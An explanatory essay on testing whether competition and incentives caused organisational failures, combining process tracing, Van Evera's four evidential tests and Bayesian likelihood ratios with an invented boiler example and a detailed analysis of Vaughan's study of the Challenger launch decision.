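# Testing whether incentives and competition caused an organisational failure

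## Structural causes, mechanisms and the tests that connect them

In the study of accidents and corporate misconduct, a structural cause is a condition of an organisation or its surroundings that makes a failure more likely regardless of who works there. The usual candidates are competition, tight budgets, deadlines and pay rules. A structural explanation can be an alternative or an addition to one based only on individuals, such as the engineer who missed a crack or the clerk who forged a signature. Investigators and scholars have offered structural explanations for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Deepwater Horizon oil blowout in 2010 and the false accounts that staff opened at the American bank Wells Fargo. The sociologist Diane Vaughan based a general theory of organisational misconduct on such causes. Critics now also argue that competition pushes AI developers,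 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to release systems before testing them properly.

It is easy to claim that incentives or competition caused an organisational failure, because nearly every organisation has a competitor, a budget and a deadline, and anyone who looks for pressure after a disaster will find some. Checking the claim takes longer and has two stages. An investigator first writes down the mechanism, meaning the sequence of steps through which the pressure would have produced the failure, and identifies the people or units that would have carried out each step. The investigator then looks for the traces that each step should have left.

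Political scientists call this process tracing. Psychologists coined the term in the late 1960s or early 1970s for studies of how people reach decisions, and the political scientist Alexander George borrowed it in 1979 for historical cases. Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* (2015), the standard handbook, describes the method as using evidence about the order and detail of events inside one case to develop or test ideas about what caused the outcome. Air-crash investigators work similarly. Wang (2020), in *Reconstructing Past Events*, studied five investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board and found that investigators typically reason from an effect back to its cause, whereas experimenters make a change and watch what follows.

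### One chain and its links

In an invented example, managers at a gas boiler maker hear that a competitor will launch a new model in October, so they set their own launch for September. To meet that date, the head of testing cuts an endurance test from six weeks to two. The shorter test misses a valve that sticks after about a month of use. A valve then sticks in a customer's house, gas leaks, and the customer ends up in hospital. Competition led to this injury through the early launch date, the shortened test and the missed fault.

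Each of these steps is a link, a claim that its own evidence can support or refute. Each can also be false while the other three are true:

- The managers promised September to a chain of shops two years earlier, before anyone had heard of the competitor. The head of testing still cut the test to meet the date, and the rest followed, but competition played no part.
- The managers did choose September to beat the competitor. The head of testing, though, cut the test because results from an older model had convinced her that the last four weeks never found anything. She would have cut it with a year to spare.
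- She cut the test to keep the date, but the test ran the valves cold and they stick only when hot. Six weeks would have missed the fault too.
- The valve stuck exactly as the story requires, but the gas came from a pipe joint that the installer had left loose.

A reporter who arrived the week after the accident would find the same facts in all of these versions: a competitor, an early launch, a short test, a faulty valve and an injured customer. Each version is a rival explanation, meaning another account of the same failure that would also fit some of the evidence. The counterfactual test, which is whether the failure would probably have happened without the proposed cause, distinguishes them from the original story. In every version, the customer would probably still have been injured without the competitor. The remedies also differ, since one version calls for a hotter test and another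 for a better installer, and relaxing the launch dates would not have fixed either problem.

Bennett and Checkel illustrate the next step with an older analogy. Someone walks into a room and finds fifty dominoes lying flat. The first may have toppled the rest, or somebody may have bumped the table. Looking only at the first and last dominoes will not settle which happened, but the way the ones in between have fallen might, and so might a neighbour who heard them go down one after another. Investigators never observe causation directly, so they work out what else should be true if a mechanism operated, then check whether it is.

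A document can be part of the causal chain or only evidence about it. If the head of testing read a memo about the launch date and cut the test because of it, the memo is a link in the chain. If she had already decided, and the memo only shows what the managers were thinking about, it is what Bennett and Checkel call diagnostic evidence. They compare it to the dye that doctors inject before a scan, which makes the flow of blood visible without changing it. Accident reports often quote a memo about the schedule as if its existence proved that somebody acted on it.

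### A tendency and a single case

People who blame competition for a failure tend to conflate two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that competitive pressure raises the rate of failure in general. The second is that it contributed to this particular failure through the people involved, and that the failure would probably not have happened without it.

Suppose that one in ten rushed boiler launches ends in a serious fault, compared with one in twenty unhurried launches. Rushing then doubles the rate of serious faults, so the general claim holds strongly. But of the ten faults in every hundred rushed launches, five would have happened anyway (assuming that haste never prevents a fault), and nobody can tell from the rates which five. A firm accused over one of the ten can fairly reply that the doubled rate implies about an even chance that rushing caused its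 fault.

Competition might make most boiler makers more careful, because customers leave a maker whose boilers leak, and so lower the average rate of faults. It could still have caused the accident at the one firm whose managers responded by skipping a test.

Researchers test the general claim by comparing many firms under more and less pressure and reasoning forward from pressure to outcomes. Investigators test the particular claim by reasoning backward, as Wang describes, from the failure to its causes. The results from many firms give investigators a sensible starting probability, but they don't replace the evidence in the firm's own files.

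A pressure that every firm faces cannot by itself explain why only one of them failed. Suppose five boiler makers all heard about the October launch, and only one injured a customer. Competition was the same for all five, so the explanation must also include something particular to that firm. Perhaps it alone let the head of testing shorten a test without a second signature. Competition may still be a cause, as oxygen is of every fire, and it may well pass the counterfactual test. But a useful structural claim names both the pressure and the arrangement inside the firm through which it affected the decision.

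Comparing the failed firm with the other four helps to a limited extent. If one of them matched it in everything except the second signature, the signature would be the most likely cause of the failure. But no two firms match that closely, and Bennett and Checkel recommend also tracing the process behind the remaining differences, to check that none of them was responsible.

Studying only failures can mislead an inquiry because accident reports don't show how common a suspected cause was among successes. Suppose 80 of 100 launches were rushed, and 10 launches failed, 8 of which had been rushed. Rushed and unrushed launches failed at the same rate, one in ten. Someone who read only the 10 accident reports would find haste in 80% of them and might conclude that haste is dangerous. To see the mistake, they would also need records of the 90 successful launches, of which 72, also 80%, were rushed.

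Methodologists disagree about how far this problem extends. Some hold that any study of a single case, or of cases that all ended the same way, is weak. Bennett and Checkel answer that tracing the process within one case can produce a convincing explanation if the right evidence is accessible. Each position seems correct about a different kind of claim. Nobody can estimate the effect of haste on the rate of failure from failures alone. But a dated record of why a manager cut a test is evidence about that decision even if nobody studies another firm. Successes still matter when studying a single failure, because they show how common a piece of evidence is. A memo urging staff to hit the launch date is less damning if the same memo appears in the files of seventy-two launches that hurt nobody.

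### Four tests

How much a piece of evidence should change an investigator's view of a claim depends on how strongly it would be expected if the claim were true and how surprising it would be if the claim were false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera combined these two considerations into four tests, which Bennett and Checkel explain with examples from police work.

A straw-in-the-wind test uses evidence that the claim makes more likely but doesn't guarantee, and that could also have other causes. For example, test engineers at the boiler firm worked weekends in August. This weakly supports an explanation based on schedule pressure, but engineers work weekends for many reasons, and a rushed team might not have done so.

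A hoop test uses evidence that must exist if the claim is true but may exist even if it is false. In a murder case, if the accused was not in the state on the day of the murder, the case against him collapses. If he was, that is only weak evidence of guilt, because several million other people were there too. At the boiler firm, if the September date caused the head of testing to shorten the test, she must have known about the date before she cut it. If the test plan predates the decision on the launch, the claim fails. Showing that she knew the date would support the claim only weakly, because everybody else in the building knew it too.

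A smoking-gun test relies on evidence that would be very unlikely unless the claim were true, such as meeting minutes recording that the firm dropped four weeks of testing to keep the launch date. The absence of such evidence proves little, because managers seldom write down their worst decisions.

Investigators rarely have the evidence for a doubly decisive test, which can either confirm a claim or rule it out. A bank camera that captures the robbers' faces provides such evidence, because it convicts the guilty and clears everyone else. Suppose the boiler firm's planning software made anyone who changed a test choose a reason on the spot, and then locked the entry. An entry reading "launch date" would nearly prove the claim, and any other reason would nearly disprove it, unless the person had lied.

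The political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs assigned illustrative probabilities to the four tests, and Bennett reprints them in an appendix to *Process Tracing*. The table gives their values and shows how each test would change the probability of a claim that an investigator initially thought was 50% likely to be true.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Claim after finding the evidence | Claim after failing to find it |
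|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking-gun | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Passing a hoop test supports the claim barely more than passing a straw-in-the-wind test does, but failing it nearly rules the claim out. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports the claim, while failing it weakens the claim only slightly.

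The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, a gun in a suspect's hand is weaker evidence if the murder took place at a shooting range. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the four labels because evidence supports a claim by degree rather than by type, and because talk of passing and failing encourages people to treat a matter of degree as a yes-or-no result. This is a fair criticism, and the labels are best kept as names for ranges on a scale of evidential strength. They are still useful for planning a search because they prompt an investigator to ask which document, if missing, would refute the claim.

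### The odds formula

The scale itself comes from Bayes' rule, the eighteenth-century result on how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | rival)

Prior odds are the odds on the claim against its rival before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(evidence | claim) is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

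In the boiler example, the claim linking the date to the test is that the head of testing cut the test to keep the September launch. The rival claim is that she cut it because she believed the last four weeks were useless. An investigator with no reason to favour either starts by giving each a probability of 50%, which is odds of 1.

Suppose investigators find a memo in which a director stresses the importance of the schedule. Such a memo is 95% likely to exist if the claim is true, but 80% likely to exist even if the claim is false, because directors send memos like this before nearly every launch. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19, so finding the memo raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only 54%. Looking for the memo is a hoop test, and its absence would be more informative. The ratio would then be 5/20, and the probability of the claim would fall from 50% to 20%.

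Now suppose the investigator finds meeting minutes recording that the firm dropped the test to meet the deadline. Few people write such things down, so the chance of finding such a record is only 20% even if the claim is true, and 1% if it is false. The ratio is 20, so starting again from 50%, the probability of the claim rises to 95%. The minutes raise it far more than evidence that was likely whether or not the claim was true, even though they were unlikely to be found in either case, because only the ratio affects how far the probability moves from a given starting point.

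Finally, the investigator may search the places where such a minute should be and find nothing. The chance of this is 80% if the claim is true and 99% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 80/99, about 0.81, so the probability of the claim falls from 50% to 45%.

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence, provided that neither piece makes the other more likely once we know which explanation is true. The memo and the minute together give a ratio of 23.75 and a probability of 96%. The memo and an empty search together give 49%, which is about where the investigator began. Fairfield and Charman prefer to use logarithms, so that the weights of evidence can be added. On a decibel scale, the memo weighs 0.7, the minute 13 and the empty search −0.9. These weights are a fair guide to how much emphasis each deserves in a report.

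Whether the 5-point drop after the empty search is too small depends on how the 20% was reached. In his appendix, Bennett suggests splitting such a figure into the chance that the process left a trace, the chance that those who held the trace kept it and handed it over, and the chance that the investigator's effort would uncover it. Chances of 50%, 50% and 80%, for example, multiply to 20%. At a firm whose rules demanded a written reason for every shortened test, and whose archive was complete, the figure might be 80%, and an empty search would then lower the claim's probability to 17%. Bennett gives the example of Iraq. In 2003 it was not wholly unreasonable to suppose that Saddam Hussein was hiding evidence of weapons of mass destruction. Once the US Army had occupied the country and searched it for months, the lack of evidence counted more heavily against the claim that he had such weapons.

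Evidence can also fit a claim and still count against it. In another of Bennett's examples, detectives have two equally likely suspects. One is a trained killer who owns ten weapons, including one gun, and the other is a jealous lover who owns only a gun and a knife. Each was equally likely to use any weapon they owned. The victim was shot, which is consistent with the trained killer being guilty but lowers the probability of his guilt from one in two to one in six, because the lover was five times as likely to use a gun. In the boiler case, a test report that does not comment on the shortened test is compatible with a rushed test, but such a report is more likely if the engineer thought two weeks were plenty.

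Bennett uses Nina Tannenwald's study of why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945 as a real case. Her explanation is a taboo, and the main rivals are deterrence and a lack of military usefulness. Bennett gives the taboo a prior of 40%. He estimates a 90% chance that someone raised a moral objection if the taboo explains a given decision, and a 70% chance if it does not. Finding such objections, as Tannenwald did, raises the taboo's probability only to 46%, though their absence would have cut it to 18%. She also found advocates of nuclear use complaining that the norm constrained them. Bennett puts the chance of that at 20% if the taboo was at work and 5% if not, so the complaints alone raise the probability from 40% to 73%. Fairfield and Charman object to the 40% prior because Bennett calls the three explanations equally plausible at first glance, so each should have started at a third.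 With that prior, the complaints bring the taboo to 67%, which is lower than Bennett's figure but still a large increase.

Their deeper complaint is that many analysts compare a claim only with its denial, although a claim can be false in countless ways. Suppose a suspect's glove is found at the scene of a crime. The glove is quite likely to be there if a bitter former spouse with access to his wardrobe committed the crime and framed him, but very unlikely if a stranger did it. The denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, therefore has no value until the analyst names a specific rival. For an organisational failure, the rival has to be an explanation such as "she thought the last four weeks were useless" rather than just "it was not the schedule".

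Rival explanations need not exclude each other. The head of testing may have doubted the value of those four weeks and also felt the deadline. The *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* counts Zaks's 2017 work among the two main advances in the method. Zaks distinguishes three kinds of rival (coincident, congruent and inclusive) besides the mutually exclusive kind. The formula still applies if the investigator first redraws the options so that only one can be true, for instance the deadline alone, the doubts alone, both together, or neither. This takes more work and requires evidence that would look different if both motives were present, but it is closer to how people make decisions.

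### Objections

All the probabilities in these examples are judgements. No one has counted how often managers who cut a test to meet a date record it in a minute. Some of these judgements greatly affect the result. The minute raised the claim to 95% because its chance under the rival explanation was 1%. If that chance were 5%, because an engineer might write a self-serving note blaming the schedule for his own decision, the claim would reach only 80%. At 10%, it would reach 67%. Fairfield and Charman themselves concede that numbers in qualitative research carry "a substantial dose of arbitrariness".

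But anyone who draws a conclusion from a memo has already made these judgements, usually without noticing. Writing them down lets a critic see which one to challenge. Two readers with different priors may still agree on whether a document should raise or lower their confidence, and strong evidence narrows the gap between them. After the minute, someone who gave the claim 10% would move to 69%, and someone who began at 80% would move to 99%. After the memo alone they would be at 12% and 83%, about as far apart as before. Investigators can also state ranges, or ask a panel of people with no stake in the case to estimate the ratios, as the sociologist Peter Abell has done. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, defend the approach against critics who doubted that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Researchers have been slow to adopt it. In 2015 Bennett knew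 of no full study that used explicit numbers, and Fairfield and Charman presented theirs, on a Chilean tax reform of 2005, as the first systematic application to a case with many pieces of detailed evidence. It is probably best to use the formula to find the one or two judgements on which a conclusion most depends, and not to rely on the second digit of the answer.

Hindsight does more damage than arbitrariness because it biases the numbers in one direction. People who know how a story ended tend to overrate how predictable the ending was. After the accident, the director's memo about the schedule reads like an ignored warning, and the reader forgets how many harmless launches had similar memos. Suppose an investigator therefore puts the chance of the memo under the rival at 20% when it is really 80%. The ratio jumps from 1.19 to 4.75, and a routine memo raises the probability of the claim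 to 83%. The injury itself should add no support to this link, because the customer is injured under both the claim and the rival.

Investigators can partly solve this problem by fixing their estimates before they open the files. In the Tannenwald case, Bennett points out, scholars who disagreed about whether the taboo existed could still have agreed in advance that complaints about it would count as evidence for it. Checkel went further and used interviews and documents to predict what the classified minutes of certain European meetings would contain. When the archive released the minutes, they matched his predictions. Such predictions are hard to contaminate with hindsight. Investigators can also sample launches that went well and count how many have a memo. If eight in ten do, the 80% estimate is based on data rather than a guess.

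Investigators should also prefer what people wrote before the failure to what they remembered afterwards, and weigh each witness's interests. A manager who admits that he pushed for the cut is more believable than an engineer who blames the manager. Five witnesses who all heard the story from the same colleague should count as one. At the values in the table, five independent pieces of straw-in-the-wind evidence would raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 88%, but one piece repeated five times would raise it only to 60%. These precautions don't entirely remove hindsight, since the firm is being investigated only because the boiler failed.

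The remaining objection is that a chain of causes has no natural end. A meeting came between the launch date and the short test, a phone call came before the meeting, and someone changed their mind during the call. Competition had its own causes too, in the demands of investors or the history of the industry. Critics of explanation by mechanism have called this an infinite regress. Bennett and Checkel accept that every such account is provisional, and that someone can always overturn it by showing that a finer step did not happen, but they deny that this makes the choice of stopping point arbitrary. A study of the Cuban missile crisis might begin when President Kennedy learned of the missiles, with the Russian Revolution, or with human evolution, depending on whether the question is about crisis decisions, rivalry between great powers or the human disposition to fight. An account can also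 start too early. Critics faulted Robert Putnam's account of Italian politics for beginning in the eleventh century and skipping most of what came after.

A structural claim more or less fixes the starting point of the investigation, which is the moment when the pressure it names first reached someone who could act on it. An investigator can stop dividing the links when a further division would not change which explanation the evidence favours. The phone call needs examining only if it could show that the head of testing had other reasons. Each added link is also one more thing that might be false, so a longer chain is less certain. Bennett and Checkel remark that, to decide whether an animal is a duck, a thousand quacks are little better than a few, and it makes more sense to watch it fly. Similarly, once an investigator has some evidence about a link, a different kind of evidence is more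 useful than more of the same.

A link added to a causal explanation is most suspect when it is added to rescue a claim. If the managers turn out to have fixed the September date before the competitor announced anything, a defender of the competition story may answer that they had anticipated the announcement. That could be true, but it is a new link and needs its own evidence, such as a market forecast in the files that predates the decision. The larger the change to the explanation, the more new evidence Bennett and Checkel ask for, since otherwise any claim could be reconciled with any fact by adding another step.

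Sometimes the evidence is insufficient, and an honest investigation ends without an answer. The safety board's inquiry into the 1991 crash of United Flight 585 reached no conclusion about the cause. According to Wang, the answer came from the investigation of the 1994 crash of USAir Flight 427.

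## The Challenger launch decision

The investigators of United Flight 585 had too little evidence to name a cause. Diane Vaughan had a great deal to work through when she studied the space shuttle Challenger accident, because NASA and its contractors had recorded nearly every decision about the part that failed. She began with a structural explanation, but found that one of its links was false when she checked it against those records. Over the following years she worked out a different mechanism by which the same pressures led to the accident.

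Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its solid rocket boosters. The rings in one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the booster wall. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate, led by former Attorney General William Rogers. It learned that NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after flights for years. It also learned that, in a teleconference the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had warned that the cold could stop the rings from sealing. Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, and Thiokol's executives went ahead anyway. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission concluded that the Marshall managers had known, or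 should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to tell senior shuttle officials.

One explanation of the launch decision is that managers under pressure to keep the schedule knowingly took a risk, and broke NASA's rules on reporting safety concerns to do so. They seemed to have a clear financial motive. Congress had given the shuttle too little money, so NASA relied on fees from companies that wanted to put satellites in orbit, and more flights meant more fees.

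### Competition, scarcity and rule-breaking

In 1983 Vaughan had published a theory of organisational misconduct that fitted this story closely. She adapted it from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that people turn to deviance when society urges them towards goals they cannot reach by approved means. As Vaughan (2004) summarises her theory in *Theorizing disaster*, competition and scarce resources press an organisation to break laws and rules, its structure and routines give its members the opportunity, and its regulators systematically fail to deter them. At the time of the accident she was comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. She wanted to add a case of misconduct by a large organisation that did not seek profit, and she expected NASA to fill one chapter.

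The popular explanation of the launch assumed that NASA's managers were "amoral calculators", Robert Kagan and John Scholz's 1984 term for managers who break the law when they expect to gain more than they would lose from the penalty. In 1998 Vaughan pointed out in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that scholars had often invoked this hypothesis and seldom tested it. Statistical studies had linked economic strain to lawbreaking, but they compared whole firms and so could not show how anybody inside one had reached a decision. The direct evidence came from a few famous cases, such as that of the Ford Pinto, in which officials had weighed the cost of redesigning the car against the expected deaths from leaving it alone, at $200,000 a life. Peter Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits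 in only two. On that small sample, an investigator might have given the amoral calculator explanation a starting probability of about one in eight for NASA, far lower than most readers of the commission's report would have given it.

### The disputed rules

Vaughan's definition of misconduct required that somebody had broken a rule, so checking for violations was a hoop test for her claim. The summary volume of the commission's report listed alleged violations on the eve of the launch, on two occasions in 1985, and earlier. Vaughan chose the three most disputed and compared them with NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that NASA's staff had complied with the rules in all three. She rejected her hypothesis and started again.

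The dispute about waivers shows how outsiders misunderstood NASA's procedures. The commission took paperwork that the rules required as proof that somebody had broken them. After severe O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, an official status for a safety problem serious enough to justify a decision not to launch. The manager of the booster project then waived the constraint before each later flight that year, though nobody had fixed the joint. Vaughan watched video recordings of the hearings and saw the commissioners grow angry. They kept asking why anyone would waive a launch constraint, as if waiving it meant ignoring it. At NASA, however, a constraint required an extra review before launch. After that review, with an engineering risk assessment in hand, the responsible people could sign and file a waiver that allowed an exception.

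This shows that the manager didn't break a rule. It doesn't show that the extra reviews were any good, and NASA kept flying with a problem it had classified as serious enough to stop a launch.

The commission also reported that Leon Ray, a NASA technician, had called the booster design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo. Vaughan found the memo in the National Archives. Ray had written that "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and had listed changes that would make it acceptable. He later joined the team that made those changes. The commission had presented the first step in a repair as a warning that managers ignored. Vaughan calls this a misrepresentation, and it does misrepresent what happened, because a reader of the summary would not learn that NASA acted on the memo. But the two wordings are closer than she allows, since Ray must have thought something was wrong with the design if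 he found "no change" unacceptable.

She read other alarming words in the same way. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer with long experience of the O-rings, warned in 1985 of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joint. "Catastrophe" was also one of the grades NASA gave shuttle parts, based on the worst result of each part's failure, and over 700 parts shared that grade with the boosters. When engineers wanted to frighten each other, they used euphemisms such as "a bad day".

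The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the charts that engineers prepared for the boosters before each launch. The commission had examined only the booster charts. Vaughan looked at charts for other parts of the shuttle and found the same words throughout the programme. A NASA document written before the first shuttle flight explained that engineers had to identify whatever risk remained after they had done everything they could, and then decide whether it was acceptable. Since the phrase also appeared on the charts of parts that nobody blamed for the accident, it was very weak evidence of recklessness, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

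The commission seems to have made these mistakes in good faith. The President had given it three months. It recruited government investigators, who interviewed 160 people and briefed the commissioners on what mattered. The commissioners searched the documents by keyword, which separated each memo from the ones around it. The investigators also knew that the launch had ended in disaster, and they recommended witnesses who could explain bad decisions. Fifteen working engineers had taken part in the teleconference, and the commission heard from the seven who had opposed the launch but from none of those who had favoured it.

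Vaughan had the same archive and almost ten years to read it. She drew on over 122,000 pages of NASA documents (her 1998 article mentions more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents), about 9,000 pages of transcripts from the 160 interviews, and 2,500 pages of testimony from the public hearings. Nearly 60% of those interviewed had never testified before the commission. She used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the engineers' risk assessments for every shuttle launch. She also interviewed key people at NASA and Thiokol, leaving the five central managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them things that the commission had not. She took the controversial decisions in order from 1977 onwards, rather than sorting statements by topic, and compared what people said about each one later with what they had written at the time. She published the result, *The Challenger Launch Decision*,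 in 1996.

### How damage became acceptable

The commission had described a long struggle between cautious engineers and managers devoted to the schedule. In the records from before the teleconference, Vaughan found the two groups agreeing to fly. They reached agreement through a sequence of five steps, which they repeated as new damage appeared:

1. After a flight, engineers inspected the recovered boosters and found O-ring damage that they had not predicted.
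2. They treated the damage as a sign of danger and of a higher risk than before.
3. They analysed it, looked for its cause, ran tests and made a repair or adjustment.
4. On the strength of this work, engineers and managers classed the joint as an "acceptable risk" and recommended the next launch.
5. The shuttle flew and came back.

When the engineers first accepted the risk, they set a numerical standard for the erosion they could tolerate. After the next successful flight, that standard became a precedent, and they measured later damage against it, although they had originally expected none. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a technical anomaly as normal after repeated use without disaster.

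Each decision looked reasonable at the time. Most flights came back with no booster damage. When damage did appear, it seemed to have a cause specific to that flight, the engineers dealt with it, and several flights without damage followed. They also had a second O-ring behind the first as a backup. If every flight had returned with damage from the same cause, the warning would have been much clearer.

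This is the best-supported part of the mechanism. The charts for each launch predate the accident, so hindsight cannot have influenced them. The engineers who prepared them also opposed the Challenger launch. If managers had been overruling worried engineers since 1977, those engineers would be unlikely to have written the case for each flight.

The records from Thiokol are less complete. Meiksins (1997), in a largely favourable *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, noted that Vaughan seemed to have limited access to events inside the company, whose engineers may have been more worried than their charts suggest. When NASA asked them about the cold, they recommended against launching, which was extremely unusual, and did so without hard data. One might expect this from people who had been uneasy for some time.

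### From the budget to the engineers

The five steps explain how the engineers came to accept more and more damage, but not why they kept flying instead of stopping to solve the problem. Competition and scarcity are again part of the explanation. In the 1970s, with the Vietnam War draining the federal budget, NASA won approval for the shuttle by promising a "space bus" that would fly many missions a year and largely pay for itself. It then had to run the shuttle like a business. Vaughan calls the result the culture of production. People who worked on the shuttle had to keep up the rigorous, quantitative engineering of the Apollo moon programme while meeting cost and schedule targets and complying with a growing mass of rules, many of which NASA needed to supervise its contractors.

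According to Vaughan, the three demands on the booster group reinforced each other. The engineers trusted numbers, and their tests and calculations supported using the joint. They knew that it worked but not why, and a halt long enough to find out would have cost money and taken time. Following every procedure reassured them that they had the right answer. Nobody had to order them to weigh safety against cost, because engineers learn in training and at work that every design is a compromise among safety, cost and time.

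Much of the evidence for this link comes from interviews. A manager of the booster project told Vaughan in 1992 that he had spent far more time each day on parachute problems than on the joints. If the parachutes failed, the boosters would sink and NASA would lose expensive hardware, whereas the eroding O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". His account clearly illustrates how a budget can affect an engineering decision without anybody breaking a rule. He gave it six years after the accident, but it is more credible because he was speaking against his own interest. An engineer told investigators in March 1986 that people working round the clock didn't need anyone to tell them the schedule mattered, but this remark is only weak evidence.

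NASA's record of delays counts against the cruder claim that the schedule overrode everything. NASA postponed launches often enough for the press to criticise it. It delayed Challenger three times and the preceding flight, by the shuttle Columbia, seven times. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier brought about a two-month delay. Vaughan uses these delays to argue that NASA did not have a reckless, "macho" culture. They are also slightly awkward for her own account, because a group that could delay launches for two months might have been able to delay them for longer.

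The counterfactual test is also harder to apply to the budget than to any single decision. Nobody can observe the same shuttle programme with more money. The nearest comparison is Apollo, which had more extensive testing early in development, but it differed from the shuttle in many other ways, and three of its astronauts died in a fire in 1967. The claim that tight budgets encouraged NASA to keep flying is plausible, and good testimony supports it. But Vaughan's evidence that the engineers normalised the damage is stronger than her evidence that they would not have done so at a better-funded agency.

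### Why the reviewers did not intervene

NASA had set up several checks against errors of this kind. Before a launch, every risk assessment went through a four-level Flight Readiness Review, in which people from outside the group tried to find flaws in the engineers' reasoning. The commission believed that middle managers had hidden the O-ring problem from their superiors, but Vaughan found that everyone knew about the damage and that people higher up had little means of judging how serious it was. At the lowest level of the review, participants argued all day over thick packs of charts. The top-level review had only two pages of charts, lasted ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. Safety officials outside the project inspected it only occasionally and depended on its engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

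Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to describe how an organisation's division into layers, sites and specialisms, and the volume of paper they exchange, prevent people from understanding each other's work even when nobody is hiding anything.

Because participants signed the documents at each level, a researcher can follow an assessment upwards and see what information was left out. A committee of the House of Representatives, which investigated after the commission, concluded that the reviews could not be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that the project had already judged acceptable. Senior managers later testified under oath that they would have stopped the launch if they had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers resisted it. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998), a hostile review of Vaughan's book, treats that testimony as proof that the disaster was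 avoidable. The testimony is somewhat less credible because the managers had a strong reason to say this after seven people had died.

### The night before the launch

Vaughan reconstructed the teleconference last, from the accounts of all 34 participants. They were in Utah, Alabama and Florida, and had no video link. The forecast for that night was 22°F, according to the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

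The engineers had set themselves a deadline because costly preparations at the launch site would begin at midnight. To meet it, they divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts and criticised the engineers' argument more harshly than usual. Thiokol's staff then left the line for a private discussion, during which the company's managers reversed their engineers' recommendation. Thiokol rejoined the call and endorsed the launch. Nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people there had been expecting a cancellation.

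Boisjoly could not quantify his concern. In an interview with a NASA historian that Vice quotes, he said he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". The data for a stronger argument existed, but nobody had charted it in time. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear correlation. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage rather than a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing during the call because NASA's customs restricted who could speak during an engineering decision.

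Vaughan concluded that the participants had behaved as they always did. They demanded numbers, kept the schedule in mind, deferred to rank and followed procedure, and so they accepted one more anomaly.

### Roulette, puppets and power

Feynman accused NASA of playing Russian roulette because officials took each safe return as a reason to fly again despite O-ring damage. Vaughan rejects the accusation because the engineers analysed the damage afresh. But she also writes that successful missions helped to convince them that the joint was safe, which was a large part of Feynman's complaint.

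The earlier successful flights were very weak evidence that the shuttle was as safe as NASA's management believed. Management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The Challenger disaster came on the 25th shuttle launch. At Feynman's odds, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 79% of the time, so the 24 successes favoured management's figure over his by a ratio of only 1.27. Allinson also quotes Feynman's comparison with a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the engineers cannot claim a safety factor of three, because they did not design it to crack at all. Likewise, nobody designed the O-rings to erode. Vaughan's explanation of why the engineers failed to see this answers the suggestion that they knew they were gambling, but it does not make their reasoning any better.

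Her check of whether managers followed the rules has a similar limit, because a manager can comply with every rule and still knowingly take an unjustified risk. A calculating manager might be especially careful with his paperwork. Meiksins wrote that Vaughan's argument from rule-following "tends to assume what needs to be proven". Other evidence bears more directly on what people believed. The engineers who later objected had helped to write the earlier risk assessments, some engineers on the call favoured launching, and NASA's managers stood to lose a great deal if the shuttle was destroyed. These facts should lower the probability of the amoral calculator explanation well below the one in eight it might have started with, though not to zero.

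Allinson mainly objects to the word "mistake". He points out that Vaughan herself describes top officials cutting safety staff, reducing tests and purposely weakening the internal safety system, and he asks how such choices can be part of a routine error. He is right that they were choices. Vaughan agrees that politicians and NASA's leaders shaped the decision, but she found no sign that they intended harm or broke the law. Allinson replies that managers must sometimes go beyond the rules, or even break them. That is a moral claim about blame, and an investigator could accept it without changing any step in Vaughan's causal explanation.

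Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, and most of them corrected only small facts. Boisjoly, who had opposed the launch more vigorously than any other engineer, objected to the mechanism she proposed. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets," and felt that her account denied his capacity to act. The others' agreement is weaker evidence for her account than it seems, because her book cleared several of them of misconduct.

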